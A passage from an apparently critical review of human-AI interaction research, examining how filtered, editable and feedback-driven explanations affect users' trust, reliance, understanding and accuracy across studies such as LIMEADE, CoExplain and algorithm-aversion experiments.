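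| 95% | 91.7% | 93.8% | 95% |

At the AI's real accuracy, the gain shrinks from 7.2 points to 3.2. Part of that comes from the 1.5-point rise in agreement with right advice, which may be due to chance. Without that rise, the gain would be 1.9 points. The last row is also realistic, since the best models for this task were already almost 95% accurate, according to Lai and colleagues. With such a model, people would do better with the filter than without it, but worse than if they accepted every verdict.

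However, the assumption that people would behave the same way is doubtful. People who see the AI fail on every second review have good reason to check its explanations. In ordinary use they would see fewer mistakes and might check the explanations less, which would reduce the gain further.

### Having a say and receiving a better-fitting explanation

Participants who gave their own input received an explanation filtered to fit them and had a say in what it contained, while those in the second study received a filtered explanation but had no say. Lai and colleagues use this contrast to separate the causes. Felt understanding rose in both studies, so they attribute this to the filtered explanation. Perceived usefulness rose only when participants had given their own input, so they attribute this to the opportunity to give input and control the explanation.

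The usefulness ratings combine how helpful participants found the AI's information, how much easier it made the task, and whether they would feel comfortable using the AI to find film reviews. The last question is close to asking whether they would use the AI again. If involving users raises such ratings, software companies have a commercial reason to do so even where it does not improve decisions.

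But the two studies differed in more than whether people had a say:

| | Original explanation | Panel's filter | Own filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no input | Control groups in both studies | Second study | Nobody |
| Gave input | Nobody | Nobody | First study |

Testing the two empty cells in the bottom row would have separated the causes. If people gave input and then saw the original explanation, any benefit would have to come from giving input. If they gave input and then saw the panel's filter, a comparison with the first study would show what a personal fit adds.

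Without those groups, the higher usefulness ratings could have several causes. People may have valued having a say, or they may have found an explanation fitted to their own judgement more useful than one fitted to the majority's. They had also done ten practice reviews, which the control group had not. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this difference and attribute the slightly faster work in the first study to greater familiarity with the task. The comparison between the two studies is also statistically weak. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups within each study, but not between the studies. An effect can be significant in one study and not in another even if its size is almost the same, and the researchers report no direct test of whether the effects differed.

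Later experiments have varied the two causes separately. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026) varied only the fit. All 122 participants first wrote responses to four situations. Software used these texts to build a profile of each person, estimating which kinds of information, such as price or travel, they emphasised and which they tended to mention together. Participants then read explanations of recommendations, each made up of six fixed sentences. Only the order of the sentences changed. The order was based on the participant's own profile, another participant's, or the average profile of everyone else, or it was chosen by a language model with access to the participant's profile.

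Participants answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order followed their own profile, compared with 66.0% for another person's profile, 63.9% for the average profile and 73.0% for the language model's order. Everyone had supplied the same kind of input, so the act of supplying it cannot explain the difference. Matching the order to the person can therefore matter a good deal, and it may explain some of the higher usefulness ratings that Lai and colleagues credit to control. However, the order had no reliable effect on whether people accepted the recommendations. Munduku and Negre did not include a neutral order, so some of the gap may come from other people's profiles making the text harder to follow.

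The average profile did no better than a stranger's, while the panel's filter for film reviews worked well. One likely reason is that people largely agree on which words express praise but differ in what they want to know first about an event or an offer. If so, a panel can stand in for the user only in tasks where people largely agree.

By contrast, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) studied feedback that had no effect on the AI. Participants reviewed an AI that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that most influenced each classification. One group gave no feedback. A second group corrected wrong classifications and rated the highlighted words, and a third could also replace those words with their own list. The researchers told both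 feedback groups that the system was learning from them and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated, but all three groups saw the same output throughout.

Among both 144 crowd workers and 94 students, choosing the words made no significant difference to trust, estimates of the system's accuracy or ratings of how relevant its words were. All three experimental groups read the same number of passages, so unequal practice does not complicate the comparison. In another experiment, 107 people checked whether an AI had found the faces in photographs. Those who believed it was learning from their feedback trusted it no more and considered it no more accurate than those who knew it was not. People who redrew the AI's boxes around faces perceived a greater decline in its performance over time than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. The abstract also reports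 that such feedback lowered trust, but the analysis of the trust ratings found no significant effect.

These results are evidence against a general benefit from giving input, but they do not rule out a benefit for film reviews. Honeycutt and colleagues did not ask how useful people found the system. Their participants were checking its output, not using it to make decisions, and could not see their input take effect. In the film study, people who had picked words received explanations that reflected their choices, and this may be what they valued.

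Other research suggests that even illusory control can please people. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes an earlier study in which buttons that only seemed to regulate social media content increased users' trust and sense of control. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) likewise cites evidence that controls with no effect on a system can make people feel more powerful. Having a say may therefore account for some of the higher ratings, but the two film studies cannot show how much.

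### Reasons that the filter hides

An explanation that fits the user's beliefs may hide how the AI reached its verdict. In the invented review, the AI went wrong partly because it treated "this", "story" and "no" as signs of a bad film. The filter greys out those words, so the reader is more likely to reach the right answer but less likely to notice that the AI reasons badly. The filter will also make the AI's reasoning look better than it is when the AI reaches the right verdict for bad reasons.

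Greying out the reasons a user considers irrelevant could cause serious problems for a loan officer. Suppose an AI refuses a baker's loan application largely because of her postcode. The officer has told the system that postcodes are irrelevant to creditworthiness, so it greys out the postcode and leaves the baker's late payments in colour. This makes it harder for the officer to see that the AI relied on a factor the officer objects to using.

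Greying out words can reverse the meaning of a phrase, because the filter processes each word without its context. "Not" was among the ten words it greyed out most often with both kinds of input. Greying out "not" in "not good" would leave only "good" in colour.

Lai and colleagues measured understanding with a single statement about whether participants felt they had a good understanding of how the AI makes predictions. They did not test what participants knew, so the higher ratings do not establish that participants understood the AI better. A tidy explanation made of familiar reasons could raise this rating while giving people less information about the AI. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on explanations that language models give of their own answers, similarly warns that a convincing explanation may leave out the factors that produced an answer, which makes it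 harder for people to notice when the answer is wrong.

In reply, Lai and colleagues argue that selection is meant to help people process information without being overwhelmed, and that users should keep control over what they see. They add that an explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful to the model. LIME's list of ten words is itself an approximation of what the AI did. Their design keeps the rejected words on the screen in grey, and they suggest that the contrast between grey and coloured words could alert people to an error. When faithfulness is essential, such as when engineers look for faults in a model, Lai and colleagues recommend leaving the original explanation intact and adding extra highlights to the words that fit the user's beliefs. They accept that researchers still need to find out when selection causes people to miss something important.

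The results support part of this reply. With random reviews, people rejected more wrong advice when they saw less of the AI's reasoning in colour, so hiding some of it did not make them more gullible. But film reviews are an easy case, because any fluent reader can check the AI's verdict against the text. A loan officer cannot check a forecast that a borrower will default this way, and so depends more on seeing what it is based on.

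Users also won't necessarily prefer a shorter list of reasons. Ahn and colleagues asked people to rate six styles of explanation in written scenarios about decisions such as loans and medical diagnoses. Preferences varied with the person and the situation. The researchers had expected people to value a brief explanation most when its reasons matched their existing beliefs. If that is true, satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a filter has left out something the user needed to know.

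Someone who wants to catch an AI's mistakes may need the opposite filter, which highlights the reasons she would find strange. Lai and colleagues include this option in their framework and recommend it for finding faults in a model, but they did not test it. If the loan officer thinks postcodes are irrelevant, this filter would make the postcode the most prominent item on her screen.

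## Correcting a system through its explanations, and willingness to use it again

Greying out a postcode in an explanation doesn't change how much the lending model relies on postcodes. An officer who objects to their use would want the model itself to change. If the model is a short list of weighted factors, someone can lower the postcode's weight. But many of the most accurate models are opaque. They use large sets of numbers that don't correspond to anything a person could name, so there is no postcode weight to lower.

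In *Explanation-Based Tuning of Opaque Machine Learners with Application to Paper Recommendation*, Lee, Lo and colleagues (2020) proposed LIMEADE as a way around this problem. They built it into Semantic Sanity, a public website that recommends computer science papers, and studied what users thought of the result.

### How a click changes an opaque model

Semantic Sanity uses a neural network to turn each paper's title and abstract into a long list of numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar numbers. A small classifier learns from the papers a user has rated and scores new ones for that user.

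Since none of these numbers stands for a topic, the explanation comes from a separate, simpler model that imitates the recommender using 20,000 words and two-word phrases. A term's contribution to a recommendation is its weight multiplied by how prominent it is in the paper. Four contributing terms appear under each recommended paper, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside them.

When a user gives "fairness" a thumbs-up, LIMEADE turns the click into a training example for the recommender, because raising the weight of "fairness" in the simple model would change only the explanation.

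1. It finds the 100 papers in the whole collection in which "fairness" is most prominent.
2. It averages their lists of numbers, which gives the numbers of an imaginary paper typical of the topic.
3. It adds this imaginary paper to the user's history as one she liked (or disliked, after a thumbs-down).
4. It retrains the recommender on the longer history.

Papers that resemble the imaginary one now move up her list, even if they never use the word "fairness". The method is imprecise, because the 100 papers may have other things in common. If many of them were about lending, papers on lending would rise too, even if she didn't want them. The general version of LIMEADE gives more weight to added examples that are closer to the case the user commented on. This matters for a term like "BERT", which refers to a language model in one field and a gene in another.

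Inviting comments also affects which reasons the user sees. After a few clicks on "fairness", that word would dominate the explanations and leave the user little else to respond to, so Semantic Sanity picks terms partly at random, with odds proportional to the fourth power of their contribution. A term that contributes half as much as another has one sixteenth of its chance of being picked. Lee and colleagues call this the explanation-action tradeoff, because the terms that give users most to act on are not always the ones that influenced the recommendation most.

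### Higher ratings without better recommendations

Lee and colleagues recruited 21 people with experience reading computer science papers for their user study. Each chose a topic, such as "Moderation of Online Communities", and picked three papers to start with. They spent up to ten minutes with each of two versions of the site, in varying order. In both versions, they could ask for more or fewer papers like a given one. Only the LIMEADE version showed explanatory terms and let participants respond to them.

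| Participants' judgement | Without LIMEADE | With LIMEADE | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.85 | 0.043 |
| Would use again (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.90 | 0.257 |
| Trusted this version more | 4 people | 17 people | 0.043 |
| Felt more in control | 0 people | 21 people | close to 0 |
| Found it more transparent | 3 people | 18 people | 0.012 |
| Found it more intuitive | 12 people | 9 people | 0.664 |
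| More confident of not missing relevant papers | 3 people | 18 people | 0.012 |

The difference in willingness to use the system again (0.52 points) was slightly larger than the difference in overall ratings (0.47), but it was not statistically significant. Answers to that question varied more from person to person, and 21 participants were too few to average out the variation. The study therefore shows that participants liked the LIMEADE version better, but not whether they were more willing to use it again.

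The researchers tested the recommendations themselves by giving participants a mixed list of new papers from both versions, without saying which version had recommended each paper. The version without LIMEADE did slightly better on two standard measures of ranking quality, though neither difference was significant (p = 0.218 and 0.257). Yet 18 of 21 people felt more confident that the LIMEADE version was not missing relevant papers, even though its recommendations were no better. The terms may have been part of the problem, since ten participants complained about their quality and four said that a single click changed the recommendations too much.

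Comments on terms may still help when the system knows little about a user. Lee and colleagues simulated recommendations with and without visitors' comments on terms, using 1,636 ratings from 30 feeds that the visitors had set up on the public site. When the system had only two rated papers to learn from, the comments raised ranking quality from 0.884 to 0.899, where 1 is perfect. With ten rated papers, the gain shrank to 0.005. Across all the simulations, the improvement was significant (p = 0.017).

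A user of Semantic Sanity is also the final authority on which papers she wants to read, whereas a loan officer can be wrong about whether a baker will repay. If the officer gave "late payments" a thumbs-down because she mistakenly thought they didn't matter, LIMEADE would carry her mistake into the model's advice on later applicants.

### Giving advice and liking the system

Participants who gave more advice on terms rated the LIMEADE version higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. Those who trusted it more than the other version had given advice on 5.4 more terms, on average, than those who trusted the other version more. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the good ratings came partly from being able to give advice.

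But liking the system could equally have led people to give more advice, since someone who finds the terms sensible in the first minute has a reason to keep clicking. The choice of topic could also have affected both. If the site produced good terms for one person's topic and vague ones for another's, the first person would probably have clicked more and been happier with the recommendations, even if clicking had no effect on satisfaction.

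The numbers are also fragile, because the trust comparison is between 17 people and 4, and individuals commented on between 2 and 27 terms. If one of those four had commented on 20 more terms, the difference would have almost disappeared. Lee and colleagues looked for these correlations only after the study was over.

In the comparison between the two versions, LIMEADE users both saw the terms and could respond to them, so the higher ratings could come from the explanations alone. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that saw explanations without being able to act on them. One participant said the terms were useful as "decisions rather than just explanations" and would otherwise have been annoying, but this was one person's guess, since no participant tried a version with explanations alone.

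### Adjusting a forecast and choosing it again

Experiments that assign control at random avoid the problem of keen users choosing to do more. The best known are by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: People Will Use Imperfect Algorithms If They Can (Even Slightly) Modify Them*. Participants used nine facts about each high school student to predict how the student had ranked, from 0 to 100, on a maths test. They could use a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 points on average. The model gave no reasons for individual forecasts, so these experiments test control over unexplained advice.

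The first experiment had 288 participants in four groups. Three groups chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own, while the fourth saw the model's forecasts and could use them as much as they liked. Among those with a choice, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 points and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts. In the second experiment, with 816 participants, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. About 70% chose it when they could adjust them, whether the limit was 10, 5 or only 2 points.

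The third experiment comes closer to observing reuse. The researchers assigned 818 people to make ten forecasts by accepting the model's figure, adjusting it by up to 10 points, or adjusting it freely. Participants then learned their error and earnings, and chose a method for ten more paid forecasts. Everyone could choose the model alone, their own judgement alone, or an adjustable version of the model.

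People who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with their method. They were also more likely to choose the unadjusted model for the second round (30%, compared with 12% of those who had no control). But control had little effect on whether people kept using the model at all. Across the groups, only 11% to 19% chose to rely on their own judgement alone, and the rest used the model in some form. People who had never made their own forecasts had received no feedback showing how bad those forecasts would be, which may partly explain their reluctance to rely entirely on the model.

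These choices involved money and followed real errors, so they are stronger evidence than a rating, but people made them only minutes after the first round, in the same session. The effect also extends beyond AI. In a further experiment, the option to adjust forecasts raised the share choosing a statistical model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

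Control improved accuracy mainly by persuading people to use the model, and did not help them find its mistakes. In the first round of the third experiment, people who could adjust freely made larger errors than people who had to accept every forecast (p = 0.021). In the second round, average errors were 18.2 points for those who chose the model alone, 17.9 for those who adjusted it within the 10-point limit, 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own judgement. People picked these methods themselves, so the groups may differ in other ways. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people often make the forecasts worse, but consider this acceptable if people would otherwise ignore the model.

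### Explanations with and without a chance to respond

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) included the explanation-only group that the LIMEADE study lacked. Participants imagined sorting their boss's email and reviewed 20 messages that a model had labelled "hockey" or "baseball". Half saw the three words that had most influenced each label. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named three words that should be important for the label.

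Smith-Renner and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with 178 people and a weak model (76.5% accurate in tests), then with 180 people and a strong one (94.4%). Participants rated their agreement with "I would use this model to help me sort my boss's emails", which measures stated willingness. The table shows the share who agreed, and each figure is based on about 30 people.

| Feedback | Weak model, no explanation | Weak model, explanation | Strong model, no explanation | Strong model, explanation |
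|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 37% | 87% | 80% |
| Correcting labels | 77% | 38% | 83% | 73% |
| Naming words | 77% | 48% | 67% | 90% |

With the weak model, explanations made people more frustrated and less willing to use it (both p < 0.001). The highlighted words were often poor choices, and participants knew enough about sport to notice. Naming words made people more willing to use the model than giving no feedback did (p < 0.05), and both kinds of feedback reduced frustration. The most frustrated group saw explanations but could not give feedback: 73% of them expected to be frustrated using the model, compared with 23% of those who saw no explanations and named words.

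This suggests that explanations alone would not necessarily have won people over in the LIMEADE study, though sorting someone else's email is unlike choosing papers for oneself. With the strong model, neither explanations nor feedback had a consistent effect. Willingness to use the system again depended on the combination of the two (p = 0.018) and was lowest among people who had to name words without seeing which ones the model already used. However, no pair of groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

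Participants may have been right to be less willing to use the weak model, because the explanations exposed real flaws. Feedback increased willingness to use it, even though all participants saw the model make the same mistakes.

### When feedback brings no improvement

Smith-Renner and colleagues never updated the model during the experiment. They told participants that it would learn from their feedback after the 20 emails, then asked for ratings without showing any new predictions. Participants therefore rated a model they expected to improve. Among those who had given feedback, 82% thought it would now correctly label an email it had got wrong, compared with 53% of those who had given none, some of whom believed that such systems learn from their mistakes without feedback.

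The promise would have held for the weak model. When the researchers later applied the feedback, its accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.6% with corrected labels and to 86.2% with named words. The strong model gained at most 1.4 percentage points, so users would hardly have noticed the improvement.

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) studied what happens when people can see the outcome of their feedback, using a simulated system that detected objects in images. They report that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy whether or not the system improved in response, so failure to improve cannot be the whole reason for the lower ratings. A plausible reason is that correcting a system draws attention to its errors. In the email experiment, people who named words also considered the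 weak model less accurate than people who gave no feedback did, although they were more willing to use it.

The effect of feedback on trust may depend on the task. In the newer experiments on textbook passages, feedback made no significant difference. Honeycutt and colleagues now limit their claim to tasks with an objectively correct answer, which excludes recommending papers to suit someone's interests.

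### Control over hiring advice

*Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* (Westphal, Vössing and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments that combined the two approaches, letting users adjust a system's recommendations and offering explanations for them. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that being able to adjust recommendations raises trust and compliance (following the recommendations, whether they are right or wrong).

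Zysk and colleagues compared control by the user with control by someone else. Each of their 181 participants played a team leader who rated how well three applicants fitted a job, saw a recommendation from an AI called TalentMatchPro, and rated each applicant again. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is 0 if a participant ignored the recommendation and 1 if they fully adopted it.

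| What the researchers told participants | People | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI made the recommendation | 46 | 0.06 |
| The AI followed priorities that the participant had set | 44 | 0.30 |
| A colleague made the recommendation with the AI's help | 47 | 0.25 |
| An experienced colleague had verified the AI's recommendation | 44 | 0.33 |

Only verification differed significantly from the basic version (p = 0.011, against a threshold of 0.0125 adjusted for four comparisons). Setting priorities narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.023). But people in the verification and direct control groups gave the advice almost the same weight, so these results don't show that verification works and direct control does not. The difference between direct control and the two kinds of third-party control combined was 0.01 (p = 0.904).

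Even the overall difference between the groups is uncertain (p = 0.041). Each average is based on three ratings per person, and individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.64 in the basic group. The degrees of freedom in the published test also correspond to 187 participants, six more than the final sample.

The recommendations were scripted, so setting priorities didn't change them, and no colleague had verified anything. Participants gave more weight to advice that was no better than before. The experiment had no correct answers to compare their final ratings with, so it can't show whether the extra reliance was appropriate. Participants also weren't asked whether they would use TalentMatchPro again.

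### Saying yes and coming back

Lee et al. and Smith-Renner et al. asked participants whether they would use a system, while Dietvorst et al. observed participants choosing one for a second round. All three teams saw their participants only once. A person loses nothing by saying yes at the end of a paid session, and may forget the system the next day.

In both email experiments, participants rated the ability to give feedback as very important (6.4 and 6.3 out of 7), but Smith-Renner and colleagues caution that this does not show how often people would give it in practice. On the public Semantic Sanity site, users rated papers 21,713 times and explanatory terms only 1,320 times. This gap exaggerates any reluctance to rate terms, because the site added the buttons for doing so five months after it opened.

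Those counts come from people who used the site for their own purposes, but they don't show how many came back or whether the new buttons made people more likely to return. To find out, the site's operators could give the buttons to a random half of new users and count how many in each half return after a month. They would also need to repeat the blind test of the recommendations, because users might return to a version they enjoy more even if the papers it recommends are no better.

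## Editing the rules that an explanation shows

People who clicked "fairness" on Semantic Sanity changed an opaque recommender without seeing the rule it followed afterwards. If software instead explains a loan refusal with the rule "refuse after two late payments", a loan officer may notice that the rule doesn't account for why the payments were late and want to rewrite it. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a system in which editing the explanation also changes the model.

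### How CoExplain turns a rule into a network and back

CoExplain predicts with a neural network and explains its predictions with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Users work with CoExplain in a three-step cycle.

1. *Read.* The system trains a tree to imitate the network, using the network's predictions instead of the true answers. In the user study, trees and networks agreed on about 97% of cases, so users read a close approximation of the model.
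2. *Write.* The user adds, removes or rearranges questions, or changes a threshold. The system translates the new tree into an equivalent network.
3. *Enhance.* If the user asks for help, the system trains this network on data, derives a new tree from it and shows that tree beside hers. She can accept all of it, take parts of it or ignore it, and then edit again.

One task in the study was to predict whether a person's income was high or low. In this invented edit, a user decides that long working hours can make up for less education.

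| Person | Prediction before the edit | Prediction after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Married, education above level 13 | High | High |
| Married, level 13 or below, over 36 hours a week | Low | High |
| Married, level 13 or below, 36 hours or fewer | Low | Low |
| Unmarried | Low | Low |

To translate the edited tree, CoExplain gives each question two artificial neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no". A neuron has the value 1 if its answer applies and 0 if it doesn't. A path through the tree requires several answers at once, and the network combines two answers with values *p* and *q* like this:

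*p* AND *q* = max(0, *p* + *q* − 1)

The result is 1 only if both values are 1. A married person at level 12 who works 40 hours meets all three conditions on the new path, so the path has the value 1 and the prediction is "high". If she works 30 hours, the last condition is 0, and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Two paths now lead to "high", so the network adds their values and caps the sum at 1:

*p* OR *q* = min(1, *p* + *q*)

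The actual network replaces the sudden jump at 36 hours with a smooth curve, so a small shift in the threshold changes the output slightly. This makes it possible to calculate during training whether a higher or lower threshold would reduce errors. The network also contains spare neurons with weights of zero, which have no effect until training changes those weights. Changing them can add new questions to the tree.

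Users can ask for a mild or a drastic enhancement. The mild one changes only thresholds, and users can lock any they want to keep. One participant's age limit went from 38 to 40, and he liked the clearer cut-off. The drastic one can add, drop and rearrange questions. Training then minimises the sum of three penalties:

errors on the data + λ₁ × departures from the user's predictions + λ₂ × changes to the user's tree

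The last term counts the insertions, deletions and updates needed to turn one tree into the other. The user sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂ with two sliders. The system largely keeps her rule when the weights are high, even where the data contradict it, but little of the rule may remain when they are low.

### What 43 people understood and changed

Chen and colleagues recruited 43 people through a university mailing list. Fifteen could only read the rules, 14 could edit them by hand, and 14 could edit them with CoExplain's help. Each worked on three prediction tasks, on incomes, house prices and heart disease.

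The researchers deliberately created a conflict between what participants learned and what the original AI had learned. They split the income and heart disease datasets in two by sex, and the house price dataset by the age of the building. They used one half of each dataset to produce a "guideline rule", which everyone saw as background knowledge and editors used as a starting point. They used the other half to train the AI that the read-only group saw. Chen and colleagues describe the first half as partial, textbook-like knowledge and the second as representing the real world.

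For 20 cases in each task, participants estimated what the AI would predict, first without its rules on screen and then with them. They then saw the AI's prediction and the correct answer. Editors could revise their rules between cases.

| Outcome | Read-only | Edited by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresaw the AI's prediction, income (without rules / with rules) | 66.6% / 77.1% | 80.6% / 87.5% | 81.4% / 91.9% |
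| Same, house prices | 61.6% / 61.9% | 82.5% / 89.6% | 80.6% / 87.6% |
| Same, heart disease | 60.5% / 74.4% | 89.2% / 92.8% | 84.4% / 93.9% |
| Felt able to anticipate the AI (−3 to +3) | 0.31 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| Model's accuracy on guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes separating its tree from the guideline rule | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Model's accuracy on "real-world" data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
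| Edits made | None | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Rounds of editing | None | 3.62 | 1.59 |
| Editing time | None | 7.18 minutes | 3.36 minutes |

Both groups of editors were much better than the read-only group at anticipating the AI's predictions (p < 0.0001), and they did not differ significantly from each other. Chen and colleagues credit the generation effect, the finding that people learn material better when they produce it themselves. But the editors were also predicting a model that followed rules they had written. One said, "I know which indicators will lead to which results." The read-only group had to predict an unfamiliar model that conflicted with the guideline they had just studied. To isolate the effect of writing, the researchers would need a group that reads rules written by other participants.

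The measures of agreement between model and user have a similar weakness. They compare the final model with the researchers' guideline rule, which editors started from, so much of the agreement may have existed before anyone made an edit. A participant who replaced the guideline with her own, better-informed beliefs would count as less aligned. The overall difference in guideline accuracy between the three versions was also not statistically significant, although the averages favoured both groups of editors.

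Participants who used CoExplain spent 53% less time editing than those who edited by hand, and they accepted 89.74% of its suggested changes. However, the group that edited by hand seems to be the 14 people from an earlier design study, since the participant labels match and the paper says it analyses those 14 people's predictions together with the main results. If so, they were not randomly assigned to edit by hand, although the paper says participants were. They also had to think aloud while editing in the design study, which may account for part of the difference in time.

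Chen and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to retrain the heart disease model by labelling examples. Matching CoExplain's result took 148 labelled cases, or about 16 minutes of work. But the guideline rule supplied the labels in this simulation, so the comparison measures how quickly each method reproduces the guideline.

### Foreseeing a prediction and relying on it

The study did not measure reliance on wrong advice. Participants were explicitly instructed to estimate the AI's prediction, not to make their own. They never had to decide whether a house was expensive or a patient was at risk, so nobody can calculate how often they would have followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. Participants who correctly anticipated a wrong prediction scored a point for understanding, whether or not they would have believed it.

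Understanding a model should help people reject its mistakes when they have information that the model lacks, but it helps less when the mistake comes from a rule they wrote themselves. Suppose a user believes that old houses always sell for less and adds this to the rules. The model then predicts too low a price for a well-kept Victorian house on a popular street. The user would expect that prediction and would probably agree with it.

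Being able to read an explanation's rules does not necessarily make people cautious either. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, reports that rule-based explanations often increased reliance on AI predictions, including wrong ones, without significantly improving performance. Those results come from people who were given finished rules. People who write the rules might be more critical of the predictions or might defend them as their own.

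### Building a scoring system with an algorithm's help

Some models are simple enough for people to build directly, without a neural network. One example is a scoring system, which adds up points for each feature that is present and compares the total with a threshold. Experts have often made these systems by hand. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes an algorithm that builds a more informative version from data. The algorithm selects the features and their order, and assigns points to each feature and a probability to each total.

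The dissertation *Human Integration in AI* (Kornowicz, 2025) gives an example of estimating the probability of a COVID-19 infection. These are the example's first three features.

| Feature checked | Points if present | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 | Total 4 | Total 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | +2 | 10% | – | 30% | – | – | – |
| Fever | +1 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | – | – |
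| Cough | +2 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Before any check, the probability is 10%. A patient with fatigue and a cough but no fever gets 2 points for fatigue, which raises the probability to 30%. Without a fever, the total stays at 2, but a total of 2 in the second row means 20%. The cough raises the total to 4, but the probability stays at 20%. A patient with all three symptoms reaches 5 points and 50%. A doctor who feels sure enough after one or two checks can stop there.

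In *Human-AI Co-Construction of Interpretable Predictive Models*, which is also a chapter of the dissertation, Heid, Kornowicz and colleagues (2024) let people build such lists with a web tool called PSLvis. Users add, remove and reorder features and change the points, and a chart immediately shows how well the model performs. They can also press a button that adds the feature with the most predictive value in the data. The tool calculates the probabilities, which users can't change.

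Seven university staff who advise students estimated how likely students were to complete their degree, using data on 1,804 students in Germany, 65.2% of whom had succeeded. Each adviser first rated how strongly each feature pointed to success or dropout, then estimated the chances of ten students. The advisers then made their own models, each with at most five features, and estimated students' chances again with the help of their model.

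From the model-building phase onwards, the advisers had to think aloud as they worked. The researchers recorded and transcribed these comments and sorted them into themes. One adviser added a part-time study feature because it improved the model's performance, then realised that none of the students she was assessing studied part-time. Another got an estimate of 0% for an engineering student. He objected that the chance is never zero and put it at about 60%.

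The advisers' beliefs differed greatly from the patterns in the data. They considered neuroticism the strongest sign of dropout, while a model built only from data gave most weight to poor school grades, distance learning and a late start. Heid and colleagues used the order of features and their points to track whether each adviser's current model was closer to the adviser's initial ratings or to the data-driven model. Five of the seven advisers moved towards the data-driven model. The largest jumps came from the automatic button, and some advisers then undid some of its changes. Apart from those automatic additions, most advisers ended up about equally far from their initial ratings and the data-driven model.

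The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for dropout). Lower scores mean greater accuracy.

| Adviser | Brier score of data-driven model | Adviser's Brier score, alone | Adviser's Brier score, with own model | Seconds per student, alone | Seconds per student, with own model |
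|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 110.8 | 70.8 |
| P2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| P3 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 75.4 | 94.1 |
| P4 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 54.3 | 75.4 |
| P5 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 45.2 | 31.6 |
| P6 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 42.1 | 36.9 |
| P7 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 19.2 | 104.9 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 58.5 | 67.5 |

Heid and colleagues conclude that jointly built models slightly improved accuracy but slowed decisions. The slowdown depends on one adviser, P7. Four of the seven advisers were faster with their model, and excluding P7 lowers the average time from 65.1 to 61.2 seconds. The advisers also worked silently in the first round but had to talk in the second, which could have slowed them down.

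The gain in accuracy is fragile too. When an adviser gives a student an 80% chance of success, the squared gap is 0.04 if the student succeeds and 0.64 if he drops out. With ten students, that one outcome changes the adviser's score by 0.06, twice the average improvement. Answering "65%" for every student in the full dataset would give a score of about 0.23, slightly better than the advisers' average with their models. The advisers knew this success rate from the instructions, so they might have improved just by keeping their estimates closer to it.

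A study like this is useful for seeing how people use a tool and where they get confused. For instance, advisers weren't sure what a feature called "male" meant for a female student, and one misjudged how many points she could assign. A large experiment that recorded only final answers would miss such problems. But this study had seven participants and no comparison group, and everyone did the rounds in the same order, so it can't show that building a model made anyone more accurate. Heid and colleagues say the sample is too small for statistical analysis. They also report no measure of how far advisers followed their model when its estimate was misleading.

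### Edits that match beliefs and add errors

In the CoExplain study, models that participants had edited by hand were right on 59.8% of the "real-world" cases, compared with 78.9% for the read-only model. So in at least 19 of every 100 cases, the hand-edited models were wrong where the read-only model was right, and in more if they also fixed some of its mistakes. When participants edited with CoExplain's help, accuracy was 9 points below the read-only model's. Chen and colleagues call this result near-optimal and present it as a balance between accuracy and alignment with the user, but that alignment does little for a patient whose heart disease the model misses.

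These figures don't show that each edit made the rule less accurate, and participants may even have improved it. They started from the guideline rule, not from the more accurate model, and Chen and colleagues don't report how well that rule did on the "real-world" data before anyone changed it. The result does show that a model can lose much of its accuracy when people rebuild it from partial knowledge, and that they can still understand the rebuilt model very well.

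In one participant's editing history, the first income rule was 66.02% accurate according to the tool, and the system's changes raised this to 71.77%. The participant accepted them and made further edits, after which accuracy fell to 68.64%. The system's next changes raised it to 71.89%, and more manual edits lowered it slightly, to 71.77%. The participant finally accepted a version with 73.77% accuracy.

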